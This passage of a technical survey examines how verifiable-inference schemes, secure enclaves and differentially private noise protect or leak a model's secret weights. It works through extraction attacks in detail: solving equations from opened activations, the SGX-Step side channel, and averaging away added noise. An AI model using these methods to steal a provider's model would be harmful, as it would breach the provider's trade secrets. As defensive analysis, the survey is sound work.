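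Proofs are longer and more numerous than commitments, so how well they hide the weights matters more in the long run. Standard Groth16 is perfectly zero-knowledge, so the gnark report treated the unblinded commitment as breaking a guarantee that should have been unconditional. NanoZK's appendix version uses perfectly hiding commitments to activations, but Wang argues only that the layer proofs are computationally indistinguishable from simulated ones.

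Sources disagree about whether PLONK's blinding protects against future quantum computers. Fractalyze, in notes on a hiding version of KZG, says that the blinding in the original PLONK paper does not. Sefranek's proof for the corrected version covers clients with unlimited computing power, including those with quantum computers. Fractalyze's objection may still apply to software that follows the original specification.

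Fractalyze recommends a commitment that is perfectly hiding, even against a quantum computer, but adds that the value the prover opens needs separate protection.

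## What cheaper checks reveal: opened activations and secure hardware

A full proof covers every step of a computation, which makes it slow. Faster schemes check only some of the steps, or replace the proof with a signature from secure hardware. They differ widely in what they reveal to the client, and one of the fastest reveals the weights.

### Checking one path through the network

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, published in March 2026, Pranay Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol that checks a single random path through a network. Before the service opens, the provider commits to the weights with a *Merkle tree*, a tree of hashes whose top hash fixes all the values at the bottom. Each query then takes five steps:

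1. The provider computes the answer, commits to the execution trace with a second tree, and sends the client the answer and the top hash.
2. The client sends a random challenge, which determines a path from an output neuron back to the input.
3. The provider opens the output neuron on the path, all the neurons that feed into it (its *parents*), and the weights on those connections.
4. The path continues to one of the parents, and the provider opens that neuron's own parents and incoming weights. This repeats until the path reaches the input.
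5. The client checks each opening against the two top hashes, and checks each neuron on the path against the equation aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ).

In the equation, aⱼ is the neuron's activation, aᵢ is the activation of parent i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and φ is a function such as ReLU.

The two-neuron network from the section on answers computes 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 5). On the query (1, 1), the two neurons have the values 1 and 7, so the answer is 2·1 + 7 = 9. The provider opens these three values and the outgoing weights, 2 and 1. If the path continues to the first neuron, the provider also opens its weights, 3 and −1, and its bias, −1. The client then knows five of the network's eight parameters after one query. A second query whose path goes through the other neuron reveals the remaining three.

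The check follows a path because checking isolated neurons didn't work well. Anchuri and colleagues found that a substitute model's activations usually differ from the original's only in later layers, so a random check in an early layer would probably pass. A path always ends at the input, which the client knows and the provider can't change.

For Llama-2-7B, the path check took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace and 12.44 milliseconds to check the proof. On the same machine, the full proof system zkLLM took about 67,000 times as long to prove an answer and 190 times as long to check it. However, the path check's proof is about 3.4 MB, nearly 19 times the size of zkLLM's.

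### How much the path check guarantees

The check can detect a substitute model only if the substitute's trace differs measurably from the original's. To test this, Anchuri and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, one to distinguish dogs from cats and the other to distinguish dogs from squirrels. They ran both on 3,522 pictures of dogs, with 50 random paths for each picture. For each neuron on a path, they applied the first model's weights to both models' activations and compared the results. The average difference along each of the 176,100 paths was at least 0.070.

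They also compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base model, on 25 token sequences. The difference was smallest in the first block of layers, at about 0.013, and averaged 0.267 in the last. The median was about 0.105. These measurements show that the traces differ, but they don't directly test the client's check because they use the original model's activations, which a client doesn't have.

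The experiments support a limited guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call *other-model soundness*. It covers a provider that runs a substantially different model and commits to that model's real trace. A more determined provider could instead forge a trace to fit the committed weights. Several attempts at this failed, including one on Llama-2-7B that covered about 3.5 million paths. On a small three-layer network, however, 73.3% of forgeries made by inverting the layers came within 0.1 of the true values, and none came within 0.0001. The client must accept small errors because of floating-point arithmetic, so the tolerance has to be chosen carefully.

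The protocol is not yet sound against every cheating strategy. If a provider alters one neuron in a layer of N, a single path detects the change with probability at most 1/N, or about 0.02% for N = 4,096. Anchuri and colleagues suggest the protocol for audits and for services that make many queries, where a provider that regularly substitutes models would eventually be caught and penalised.

### How quickly the openings reveal the weights

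Anchuri and colleagues state in a footnote that the protocol is not zero-knowledge, because the provider opens values in the clear. They don't calculate how fast the weights leak, but the sampling rule allows an estimate. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons, each with 4,096 incoming weights. The weights form a matrix with 4,096 rows, and each query opens one row at random.

Counting the queries needed to see every row is known as the *coupon collector's problem*. When k rows are still missing, a query opens one of them with probability k/4,096, so the next new row takes 4,096/k queries on average. Adding up the waits gives

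4,096 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/4,096) ≈ 36,400

The client spends much of that time collecting the last few rows. It has half of the rows after about 2,800 queries and 90% after about 9,400.

The path passes through every layer, so all the layers leak at once. In the Llama-2-7B test, the provider committed to 192 sets of activations. If each belonged to a layer of this size, the client would have all 192 matrices, about 3.2 billion weights, after roughly 58,000 queries. Convolutional networks leak faster because they reuse the same weights across the image, so one opened neuron reveals a whole filter. The client needs only about 3,500 queries to recover a layer with 512 filters.

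A dishonest client can collect rows in fewer queries than random sampling would take, because it sends the challenge that determines the path and the protocol doesn't require it to choose that challenge at random. It could steer each path towards rows it hasn't seen and collect all 4,096 in about 4,096 queries. The provider can prevent this by generating the challenge jointly with the client, so that neither controls it.

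Checking more paths per query makes cheating easier to detect but leaks the weights faster. The probability of finding a single altered neuron equals the expected share of the layer's rows that the client sees. For a 50% chance of finding it in a single query, the client must see half the layer's weights on average.

### Why hiding only the weights is not enough

A provider might try to stop the leak by opening only activations and keeping the weights in a zero-knowledge proof. The client could still calculate the weights. Suppose a neuron applies the sigmoid function, φ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which has the inverse z = ln(a/(1 − a)). If the provider opens the neuron's value as 0.881 and its two parents as 0.5 and 0.25, the client computes ln(0.881/0.119) ≈ 2.0 and obtains

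0.5w₁ + 0.25w₂ = 2.0

Opening the same neuron on another query gives the querying party another linear equation in the neuron's weights. Solving for the weights and bias of a neuron with 4,096 parents takes 4,097 independent equations.

In a fully connected network, the parents of any neuron are the entire previous layer, so one path opens nearly every activation in the network. Each query therefore gives one equation for every neuron in every hidden layer, and the client doesn't have to wait for the path to pass through a given neuron 4,097 times. About 4,100 queries determine the weights of all these neurons, roughly a ninth of the number needed to collect the opened rows at random.

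ReLU slows the calculation, since an output of zero shows only that the neuron's input was not positive. If each neuron is active on half the queries, the client needs about twice as many queries. Rounding in the opened values adds error, which the client can reduce by collecting extra equations. If the activations never vary in some direction, the weights in that direction stay unknown, but a copy can reproduce the answers on similar queries without them.

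As a remedy, Anchuri and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge proof that the values on the path satisfy the client's checks, with both weights and activations hidden. They expect this to be faster than proving the whole network, but leave it to future work. With 192 rows of 4,096 entries, the arithmetic on the path takes only about 800,000 multiplications, while Llama-2-7B uses billions for every token. But the proof would also have to show that the hidden values belong to the two Merkle trees, which means hashing about 6 MB of data inside the circuit. The protocol uses SHA-256, which takes many operations to express as field arithmetic, so a practical version would probably need a different hash function.

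The paper also contains a protocol that reveals much less but requires two servers that both hold the weights. If the servers give different answers, they repeatedly halve the trace until they find the first neuron on which they disagree. They then open that neuron's parents and incoming weights, and the judge recomputes the neuron's value. If the servers agree, they open nothing. The method assumes that at least one server is honest, and a provider that treats its weights as a trade secret may be unwilling to give them to a second company.

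### Sampling layers and proving them in zero-knowledge

*PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) combines random checks with zero-knowledge proofs. It lets a model owner and a data seller work out how useful a dataset would be for the model before any payment. It verifies the model's outputs with a *cut-and-choose* protocol, in which one side commits to all of its work and the other picks the parts to inspect.

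The model owner commits to the weights of each layer and to every activation for a batch of inputs. The verifier picks some inputs at random and, for each one, some layers. For each layer picked, the model owner proves in zero knowledge that the committed weights turn the committed input activations into the committed output activations. The verifier learns that the layer was computed correctly but doesn't see the weights or activations.

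Wong and colleagues consider a ten-layer model and a batch of 100 inputs, ten of which the model owner has falsified. Checking six layers on each of 25 inputs covers 15% of the computation and catches the cheating more than 80% of the time. If the model owner falsifies only one layer on one input, the chance of catching it is 15%. Checking more layers raises this chance but takes more proving time. Unlike opening more paths in the clear, it doesn't expose any weights.

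In PrivaDE, Wong and colleagues define the Merkle tree commitments without secret randomness, and the model owner publishes a separate tree for the activations after each layer. A client that knows the inputs can therefore test guesses about the weights one layer at a time, as with NanoZK's simplified chain of hashes. Adding a fresh random number to every leaf would prevent this. They tested models with at most 1.7 million weights, so their measurements don't show what resources the method would need for a large language model.

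### Splitting a model into hidden and open parts

Hiding only part of the model also saves work. *opp/ai* (Conway et al., 2024) proposes dividing a network into submodels and proving some of them in zero-knowledge with their weights hidden. The provider publishes the weights of the others, so anyone can rerun those parts and dispute a wrong result on a blockchain. In a test with a small digit classifier, proving only the first layers (16% of the model) took 36 seconds instead of just over three minutes.

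The client sees the open weights and the values that pass between the hidden and open parts, because it needs those values to check the open parts. This makes the hidden weights easier to extract. If the hidden part is a single matrix with 4,096 columns, the client sees the matrix's input and output on every query. After 4,096 queries with linearly independent inputs, it can solve for the whole matrix. If the whole network were hidden, the client would first have to work through the other unknown layers around the matrix.

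So and colleagues acknowledge that paying customers can train a copy from the answers, but argue that the price of queries is the real protection. They put the cost of an attack at c·n·(1 − p)·x, where c is the price of a query, n the number of queries needed per unit of model size, x the model's size and p the hidden share of the model. This makes the attack cheaper as the provider hides more, and free if it hides everything. The factor (1 − p) should presumably be p, since the attacker only has to recover the hidden share. Even then, a cost proportional to size would overstate the protection of a hidden matrix, because each query gives the attacker an equation for every row.

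One suggested use of the method is to protect a fine-tuned version of a public model. Developers often fine-tune with *LoRA*, which adds a small correction to some of the model's matrices and leaves the rest unchanged. Everyone already has the other weights, so only the corrections need to stay secret. But hiding only the corrected matrices can leave their inputs and outputs visible, and a client that sees them can subtract what the public matrices would have produced and solve for the corrections. The provider can make this harder by hiding a longer stretch of the network around each correction, though the proof then covers more of the model.

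PrivaDE also splits the model, into three consecutive blocks. The two sides evaluate block A under encryption, and the data seller supplies the input and receives the output. The seller also receives all of block B's weights and runs that block itself. The model owner keeps block C and runs it privately. Block B can hold a large share of the weights, such as 50,536 of 61,706 in the LeNet-5 network that Wong and colleagues describe.

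They accept this because block B is of limited use without the other two. To protect block A, they scramble its outputs with a secret mixing step and limit queries to well below 10,000, the number they cite as typical for a successful extraction. That figure comes from work on attacks that train a copy of the model, and solving equations for the parameters can take far fewer queries. The first layer of their smallest model has three filters with 26 parameters each, and a single image produces 576 outputs per filter. Without the mixing step, one image with enough positive outputs would reveal all three filters, so block A's protection depends heavily on the mixing.

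### Activation fingerprints

Some schemes send a short summary of the activations instead of a proof. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) takes the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden state once every 32 generated tokens, and encodes the values and their positions as a 258-byte polynomial. The client checks this summary by running the same model on the full text and comparing its own largest values with the encoded ones. The check allows small differences because the same model gives slightly different results on different hardware. In the experiments, the method always detected a changed model, prompt or numerical precision, and never rejected an honest provider.

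The client needs the weights to run this check, so TOPLOC suits open-weight models and is not designed to keep weights secret. A provider with secret weights could send fingerprints to a trusted auditor that holds the model. Sending them to ordinary clients would reveal internal values that the answers don't contain.

Those values could complete the attack on the last layer of a language model, which recovers the layer and the hidden vectors only up to an unknown k × k matrix. Each entry of the true hidden vector that the client learns gives a linear equation in one row of that matrix, and with enough of these equations the client can solve for the matrix. To look for the positions of the 128 values, which the polynomial doesn't list openly, the client can evaluate the polynomial at every position and discard results that are implausible as large activations.

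*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a fingerprint that the client can check without running the model. A platform that connects clients with providers trains two small networks. The provider uses the first to compress the last layer's hidden states into a vector of, for example, 1,024 numbers (about 4 KB). The client feeds this vector into the second network, which predicts a property of the prompt, such as which words it contains. The prediction works well only if the vector came from the right model. Checking takes less than 0.01 seconds, wrongly flags an honest provider on 3.49% of queries on average, and misses a substitute model on fewer than 3%.

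A provider could fool the basic version 99.90% of the time by searching directly for a vector that gave the right prediction, without running any language model. Sun and colleagues therefore added a secret that the platform issues to the client.

SVIP is also meant for models with public weights, since the platform needs the model's hidden states to train the two networks. A provider with a secret model could do the training itself, but each answer would still come with 1,024 numbers computed from the hidden states. Anyone training a substitute model could use these numbers as additional targets, and they contain much more detail than a top label. Neither SVIP nor TOPLOC includes a simulator that could produce the fingerprint from the answer alone, so neither gives a reason to believe that the fingerprint reveals nothing beyond the answer.

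### What secure hardware signs

A *trusted execution environment* runs a program in protected memory that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read. In Intel's version, SGX, the protected area is called an *enclave*. When an enclave starts, the processor hashes its code and initial data to produce a *measurement*, then signs the measurement with a key that the client can trace to the manufacturer. This signed statement, called an *attestation*, can include a public key that the enclave has just created. The enclave can then use the matching private key to sign every answer, along with the query and a commitment to the weights.

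In principle, the signatures reveal nothing about the weights beyond what the answers and the commitment do. The enclave generates its signing key independently of the weights, and the client already knows everything it signs. Someone who had the key but had never seen the model could therefore produce equally valid signatures for the same queries, answers and commitment. The simulator argument for zero-knowledge proofs works the same way. Signing also doesn't use up a limited supply of masks, so this holds for any number of signed answers.

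The measurement is an unblinded hash, so if the weights are part of the enclave's initial data, a client can test guesses about them against it. The provider can avoid this by loading encrypted weights after the enclave has started and signing a blinded commitment to them.

Attestation requires trust in the chip and its manufacturer, while a cryptographic proof relies on mathematics. A provider that extracted an enclave's signing key could sign false answers. For a provider that runs its own machines, the enclave mainly reassures the client. A provider that rents machines also relies on the enclave to hide the weights from the machines' owner.

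### Recovering weights from an SGX enclave

That second kind of protection can fail. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) recovered all the weights and biases in the first layer of a small network running inside an SGX enclave, without breaking the encryption or using the network's answers. They relied on an administrator's ability to interrupt an enclave after every instruction and see which blocks of memory it has accessed. There is a public tool for this technique, called SGX-Step.

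The attack exploits the function that computes eᶻ, which many activation functions use. SGX's standard version runs different code for different ranges of z. It stops early if z is above about 88.72, where the result is too large to store, or below about −103.97, where it is too small. The attacker can tell which range z is in by counting instructions.

Consider a neuron with one input, where z = wx + b. The attacker varies x and uses binary search to find where the instruction count changes. Suppose this happens at x = 29.24 and x = −34.99. Then

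- 29.24w + b = 88.72
- −34.99w + b = −103.97

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 64.23w = 192.69, so w = 3 and b = 1. A neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknowns, so it needs 12 such equations. The attacker uses these thresholds like the bends in a ReLU network, but can watch each neuron separately and so doesn't have to work out which one caused a change.

The target network predicted insurance costs and had 1,200 parameters in its first layer. With about 20 queries per parameter, or 24,000 in total, the average error was 0.008, but the largest was 4.5. With 25 queries per parameter, the largest error fell to about 0.26. In a second network, Spielman and colleagues obtained only partial information about the deeper layers. One layer's outputs often vary too little to push the next layer's neurons across a threshold, and the attacker may not know the signs.

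This attack requires full administrator access to the machine, so a remote client can't carry it out. The client sees only the total response time, and network delays would hide a difference of a few instructions. Possible attackers include the owner of a rented machine, an intruder who has taken control of it, and a client who runs the provider's enclave on its own hardware. A provider that delivers its model to customers in an enclave they run themselves therefore gives the querying party the access the attack needs.

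The attack also requires sending very large numbers into the network. A service that normalises or quantises its inputs would block the fast search, although a slower search might still recover some weights. Researchers have shown similar step-by-step control over AMD's SEV and Intel's newer TDX, so the problem extends beyond SGX. Spielman and colleagues recommend rewriting the mathematical functions so that their instructions and memory accesses don't depend on the input, as cryptographic libraries already do. They found that some machine-learning code was safe only by accident. In one library, the standard compiler settings made ReLU safe, but turning off optimisation introduced a jump that revealed whether a neuron was active.

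## Adding differentially private noise to the answers

With blinded commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, a client can learn about the weights only from the answers. The provider can make the answers reveal less by adding random noise to them. Ordinary customers may not mind a small error, but someone solving for the weights needs precise answers. *Differential privacy* is the standard measure of how much protection such noise gives. By that measure, noise small enough to keep the answers useful protects the weights for only a limited number of queries.

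### The definition

Let M be a randomised algorithm that takes an input D and releases an output. Differential privacy compares what M does on two inputs, D and D′, that count as *neighbours*. M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

When ε is small, the output has almost the same distribution on both inputs, so it reveals little about which one M received. If an observer considers D and D′ equally likely beforehand, seeing the output can make them at most 52.5% sure of the right one when ε = 0.1, 73% when ε = 1, and 99.3% when ε = 5.

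A common weaker version, which *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) uses, has a second parameter. It adds a small constant δ′ to the right-hand side, which is roughly the probability that the bound fails. (The prime keeps it apart from the zero-knowledge error δ.)

The definition leaves open what D is and which inputs are neighbours. That choice determines what the noise protects.

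### Protecting training records does not hide the weights

In machine learning, D is usually the training set, and two training sets are neighbours if they differ in one record. Suppose a model answers queries with y = θx, where its only weight, θ, is the average of 1,000 customers' scores between 0 and 1. Changing one customer's score moves the average by at most 0.001. If the provider adds noise of about 0.01 to the average before using it as the weight, this protects each customer's score with ε = 0.1. But a client who queries x = 1 still receives the exact weight the provider uses.

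The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is *DP-SGD*, which limits how much each record can change the weights in a training step and adds noise to every step. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (2018) notes that such training protects the records even from someone who has a complete description of the model. Because this guarantee would hold even if the provider published the weights, it does not keep them secret. The paper also studies a service that adds noise only when it answers queries, but that noise, too, is meant to protect training records.

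*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* raised the question in 2016 of whether differential privacy could prevent extraction. Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, tested this with an attack that picks informative queries from a public dataset and trains a copy on the returned labels. Their target was a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 90.8% accuracy. With 1,863 pictures of handwritten letters as queries, they trained a copy that reached 74% accuracy. When they trained the target with DP-SGD instead, the copy's accuracy fell by only between 2.3% and 7.4%, even with ε as low as 0.2, which gives the training records strong protection.

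DP-SGD does help against attacks on the training data, but it lowers the model's accuracy. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the faces a classifier was trained on, using only the labels it returned. The attack succeeded 73% of the time without a defence. DP-SGD reduced this to 44% at an accuracy of 97.3%, and to 17% at an accuracy of 61.7%. In all of these tests ε was above 3 million, which is too large for a meaningful formal guarantee, so any benefit was purely empirical.

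### Hiding one model among others

To protect the weights, D has to be the model itself, and the neighbours have to be pairs of models, θ and θ′, that the provider wants to make hard to tell apart. The noise must cover the largest difference between their answers, called the *sensitivity*:

Δ = max |f_θ(x) − f_θ′(x)|

The maximum is over all neighbouring models and all queries that the service accepts. The *Laplace mechanism* then returns f_θ(x) + e, where the noise e has probability density proportional to exp(−|e|/b) with scale b = Δ/ε. Under θ, the density of a noisy answer t is proportional to exp(−|t − f_θ(x)|/b). Replacing θ with θ′ moves the centre by at most Δ, which changes the density by a factor of at most exp(Δ/b) = exp(ε), as the definition requires.

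The *Gaussian mechanism* uses normally distributed noise instead. For ε below 1, a standard deviation of Δ·√(2 ln(1.25/δ′))/ε is enough. With δ′ = 10⁻⁵, that is about 4.8Δ/ε.

Suppose the answers are probabilities. If the provider treats every pair of models as neighbours, Δ is 1, and even at ε = 1 the noise has scale 1, which makes the answers useless. If it treats two models as neighbours only when their answers never differ by more than 0.01, noise of scale 0.01 is enough, and clients will hardly notice it. But then the guarantee covers only differences of that size, and for models whose answers differ by ten times as much, the factor e in the definition becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A client may therefore learn every answer to within a few hundredths, which gives it a good copy of the model.

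The provider also has to limit the size of the queries. In the one-weight model, two weights that differ by 0.01 give answers that differ by 0.01 at x = 1 but by 10 at x = 1,000. Without a limit on x, Δ is infinite and no amount of noise gives a guarantee.

### How the guarantee weakens as queries add up

If the provider draws fresh noise for each answer, the factors e^ε multiply, so k answers together have a privacy parameter of kε. This rule is called *basic composition*. If the provider accepts a small failure probability δ′, a tighter rule bounds the total by

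ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

For small ε, the first term dominates, so the total grows roughly with the square root of k. For 10,000 answers with ε = 0.01 each and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, basic composition gives a total of 100, and the tighter rule gives 5.8.

Even under the tighter rule, this method is hardly practical for a commercial service. To keep the total ε at 1 over a million queries, each answer's ε must be only 0.0002, which requires noise of scale 5,000Δ. With Δ = 0.01, the service would add noise of scale 50 to probabilities between 0 and 1.

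The errors of zero-knowledge proofs also add up over queries, but a provider can set each one to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ so that the sum stays negligible. The errors can be this small because a proof doesn't have to reveal anything about the weights beyond the truth of the statement, whereas an answer has to reveal something about them, since customers are paying for what this particular model computes.

Composition gives only an upper bound on what a client learns, but a simple test comes close to that bound. Suppose a client knows that the provider runs one of two models whose answers differ by 0.01 on every query, and the provider adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After one answer, the client guesses the right model 52% of the time. Averaging 10,000 answers reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.001, a tenth of the difference between the models, and the client then guesses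 wrong less than one time in a million.

### Averaging the noise away

The same averaging recovers weights. Suppose the linear model from the section on answers, with weights (2, −1, 4), has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 added to every answer. A client who solves the three equations gets each weight with an error of about 0.09. If they repeat each query 10,000 times and average the answers, the error of each average falls by a factor of √10,000 = 100, to 0.001, and the error of each weight also falls to about 0.001.

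If a provider adds the same noise each time a query is repeated, the querying party can't remove the noise by averaging the answers. The provider can do this by storing its earlier answers or by computing the noise from the query and a secret key.

But the client can send 10,000 different queries instead and fit the weights by least squares, choosing the values that minimise the total squared difference from the noisy answers. If the entries of the queries vary independently, with mean 0 and variance 1, the error in each weight is about

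σ/√n = 0.1/√10,000 = 0.001

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n the number of queries. This takes a third as many queries as repeating, because every answer now says something about all three weights. The formula also holds for larger linear models, provided n is much larger than the number of weights.

Noise is a much stronger defence against the layer-by-layer attacks on ReLU networks, which measure slopes between nearly identical queries. With two queries 10⁻⁵ apart and noise of 0.1, a slope estimate is off by about 14,000. Reducing that error to 0.01 by averaging would take about 2 trillion pairs of queries. If the queries were 1 apart, it would take only 200 pairs, but in a large network some neuron will probably switch on or off between the two queries and spoil the estimate. A modest amount of noise can therefore make exact weight recovery impractical while hardly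 slowing a client who only wants to train a copy.

Language models that sample their words already add a kind of noise, because they pick token i with probability proportional to e^(zᵢ/T), where zᵢ is the token's score and T is a setting called the *temperature*. Suppose two models never differ by more than 0.1 in any score. At T = 1, their probabilities for any token then differ by a factor of at most e^0.2, so each sampled token has ε = 0.2. For a reply of 1,000 tokens, the total is 200 under basic composition and about 75 under the tighter rule, both too high to give meaningful protection. A service that always returns the most likely token, as in FlashProve's default proof, doesn't have even this noise, so one answer is enough to tell apart two models that disagree on the top token.

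### Why useful answers can train a copy

A client can learn the service's average answer to each query by fitting a model to enough noisy answers. If the noise averages to zero, these averages are the original model's answers. Otherwise, the client learns a distorted version of the model, but customers are paying for that same version, so if it is good enough for them, it is usually good enough for someone copying the service.

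Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, proved a version of this for classifiers that return one of two labels. If the provider flips the label with a probability below one half on every input, a client who fits a model to the noisy labels recovers the original classifier exactly. The true label is still the more common one for every input, so the original classifier fits the noisy labels best. A service that flipped 40% of its labels would be nearly useless to customers, yet the majority of 101 such labels for the same input is right about 98% of the time. The client can average out the noise without repeating queries, because training pools the labels of similar inputs. Flipping more than half the labels doesn't help either, because the client can reverse them all.

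The theorem applies to a client with unlimited data and a suitable type of model. It doesn't give the number of queries needed to copy the model, which could be high for a large network. Noise therefore protects the model mainly by increasing that number.

A provider can also concentrate the noise in one region. Suppose it returns coin flips for the 20% of queries in that region and correct labels for the rest, so that 90% of its answers are right. The original model then fits the answers no better than a second model that differs only in giving the opposite label throughout the region. A client who picks between the two at random gets a copy that is right either 100% or 80% of the time, which averages to 90%, the same accuracy as the provider's answers.

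Xian and colleagues also give an example where the service stays more accurate than the client's copy. With a fixed distortion of the scores, the service was 98% accurate and the copy 90%, but the client had drawn its queries from a region where nearly all of them had the same label. With better queries and a different distortion, the copy reached 92% while the service fell to 86%. When the client optimised its queries against a network that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 8s, the copy was more accurate than the service in almost every case.

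### Noise near the decision boundary

The best-known attempt to concentrate the noise dates from 2019. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, observed that attackers who see only labels send many queries close to the decision boundary, whereas most customers' queries lie further away. Their *boundary differentially private layer* sits between a two-label model and the client and handles each query as follows:

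1. If the client has sent the query before, the layer returns the stored answer.
2. Otherwise it computes the true label. It then moves the query by a distance Δ up and down along each input coordinate and computes those labels too. (Δ is the width of the protected zone on each side of the boundary here, not the sensitivity.)
3. If all the labels agree, the layer returns the true one.
4. If any label differs, the boundary is close by. The layer then keeps the true label with probability p, flips it otherwise, and stores the result.

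The probability of keeping the label is

p = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

At ε = 1, the layer leaves a label in the zone unchanged with probability 0.84. At ε = 0.01, the value in the main experiments, the probability is 0.535, so the layer flips 46.5% of the labels in the zone.

The formula comes from a definition that compares the labels of two queries, whereas ordinary differential privacy compares two models. Given two noisy labels from the zone, the odds that the true labels are the same must lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε. If the client initially considers both labels equally likely, the odds after seeing two equal noisy labels are (p² + (1 − p)²) / (2p(1 − p)), and setting this equal to e^ε gives p. The two kinds of ε are therefore not comparable. Keeping a label with probability 0.535 corresponds to an ordinary ε of about 0.14 per label, 14 times the stated value.

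Zheng and colleagues say that a client cannot locate the boundary more precisely than the zone, however many queries they send, but a guarantee about pairs of labels doesn't establish that. Suppose a client sends 1,000 different queries from a small part of the zone that lies entirely on one side of the boundary. On average, 535 of the labels are correct, and the majority label is correct more than 98% of the time. Storing answers doesn't prevent this, because no query is repeated.

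Pure coin flips in the zone would remove this signal, but a client could still locate the boundary because the zone extends equally far on both sides of it. The client can find the two edges where the answers become random and take the midpoint. The argument that a client can't choose between two equally good models applies only to clients who look for the best fit and ignore the shape of the zone.

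In tests on two public datasets, with logistic regression and small neural networks, BDPL lowered the copy's agreement with the original by up to 12 percentage points on queries near the boundary. But the service also gave wrong answers to up to a fifth of queries in three of the four tests, and to more in the fourth. Widening the zone had a larger effect than lowering ε. At the same overall level of extraction, BDPL protected the boundary 5 to 7 points better than randomly flipping labels everywhere.

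*Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, a later version by Zheng, Ye and colleagues, extends the method to more than two labels and to image classifiers. The copy's agreement with the service's model fell by only 1.5 points when the client chose images at random, and by 4 and 2.7 points on two image sets when the client sought out the boundary. More than 90% of the service's answers were still right. A variant that spread noise over all inputs cut extraction by up to 25 points as ε fell from 0.64 to 0.01, but the share of correct answers changed by 35 points over the same range.

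Zheng and colleagues argue that small reductions matter because the last few points of agreement take an attacker the most queries to gain. In one of their tests, raising agreement from 90% to 97% took 15,000 queries, and BDPL cancelled that gain. This is a fair point for a client who needs an almost exact copy, but it matters less for one who wants to offer a competing service and can accept 90%.

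### Raising the noise as the client learns more

BDPL uses the same ε for every query. Yan, Li and colleagues called this its main weakness in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020). They noted that in BDPL's own experiments, extraction could come close to 90% when the client sent many queries.

They also designed an attack that averages out the noise. For a linear model with n inputs, the client sends n + 1 independent queries several times each, averages the answers to each query and solves the resulting equations. It starts with two copies of each query and doubles the number until a 95% confidence interval for each true answer is narrow enough. Against BDPL with ε = 1, the copied model agreed with the original on more than 80% of test inputs for every dataset, close to the result without any defence. However, their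 description of BDPL leaves out its stored answers, which should prevent a client from averaging out the noise with exact repeats. The result applies more clearly to defences that draw fresh noise each time, although a client could get around the storage by changing each query slightly.

Their own defence keeps a running estimate L of how much the client has learned. It compares the queries and answers with the provider's training data and subtracts what earlier queries had already revealed. The provider sets a limit L_max and a total privacy budget ε, and each new answer gets

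εᵢ = √(p·(L_max − L)), with p = 9ε² / (4·L_max³)

where p is a scaling constant, unrelated to BDPL's probability. It makes the area under the curve from L = 0 to L_max equal to the total budget. With L_max = 10 and ε = 20/3, for example, p is 0.1. The first answer gets εᵢ = 1, an answer at L = 7.5 gets 0.5, and at L = 10 nothing is left, so the answers become pure noise.

The monitor can also warn the provider when a client has extracted a chosen share of the model. On a spam filter with 46 inputs, the provider asked for a warning at 60% extraction. The new monitor gave one after the client had sent each query 17 times, about 800 queries in total, and had actually extracted 70% of the model. An older monitor gave its warning after the client had sent each query 36 times and extracted 90%.

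With ε = 1, the full defence held the copy's accuracy to between 50% and 60%, little better than guessing between two labels. The service stayed between about 84% and 96% accurate over 20,000 queries, depending on the settings. A client who trained a copy on 20,000 answers that accurate should do much better than 60%, so the low figure probably reflects the particular attack more than what a client could achieve.

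Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the defence slows extraction but does not prevent it, and that it works less well for models with many inputs. They also largely leave it to the design of the service to deal with collusion. If the provider tracks each account separately, an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. If it tracks all accounts together, one attacker's queries make the answers worse for everyone.

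### Tests against trained copies

Karmakar and Basu also tested adding Laplace noise to the answers, with the same digit classifier and attack. The copy's accuracy fell only slightly at ε = 8 and ε = 2. At ε = 0.25 it fell significantly, and by more than with DP-SGD at a similar ε. This is consistent with DP-SGD adding noise during training, which leaves the client with exact answers from a slightly different model.

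These ε values apply to each answer separately. If each of the 1,863 answers has ε = 0.25, basic composition gives a total of about 466, so the noise hindered this attack but gave no formal guarantee against it. Such noise would also make the answers much less useful to customers. If the sensitivity is 1, the most a probability can change, ε = 0.25 means noise of scale 4, which is enough to make the top label almost random.

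All of these tests date from 2023 or earlier and used small classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how much noise a current language model would need. The newest evidence, from 2026, is for a related method, *randomised smoothing*. The provider adds noise to many copies of the query, runs the model on each, and returns the most common label. Nearby queries then tend to get the same answer, which hides fine detail about the decision boundary. The vote becomes more stable as the number of copies grows, unlike noise added to the answer.

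In the face-reconstruction test, smoothing with 100 copies cut the attack's success from 73% to 21% and kept the classifier 98.4% accurate. Randomly changing labels did far worse, leaving the attack's success at 71% when the classifier was 95.4% accurate.

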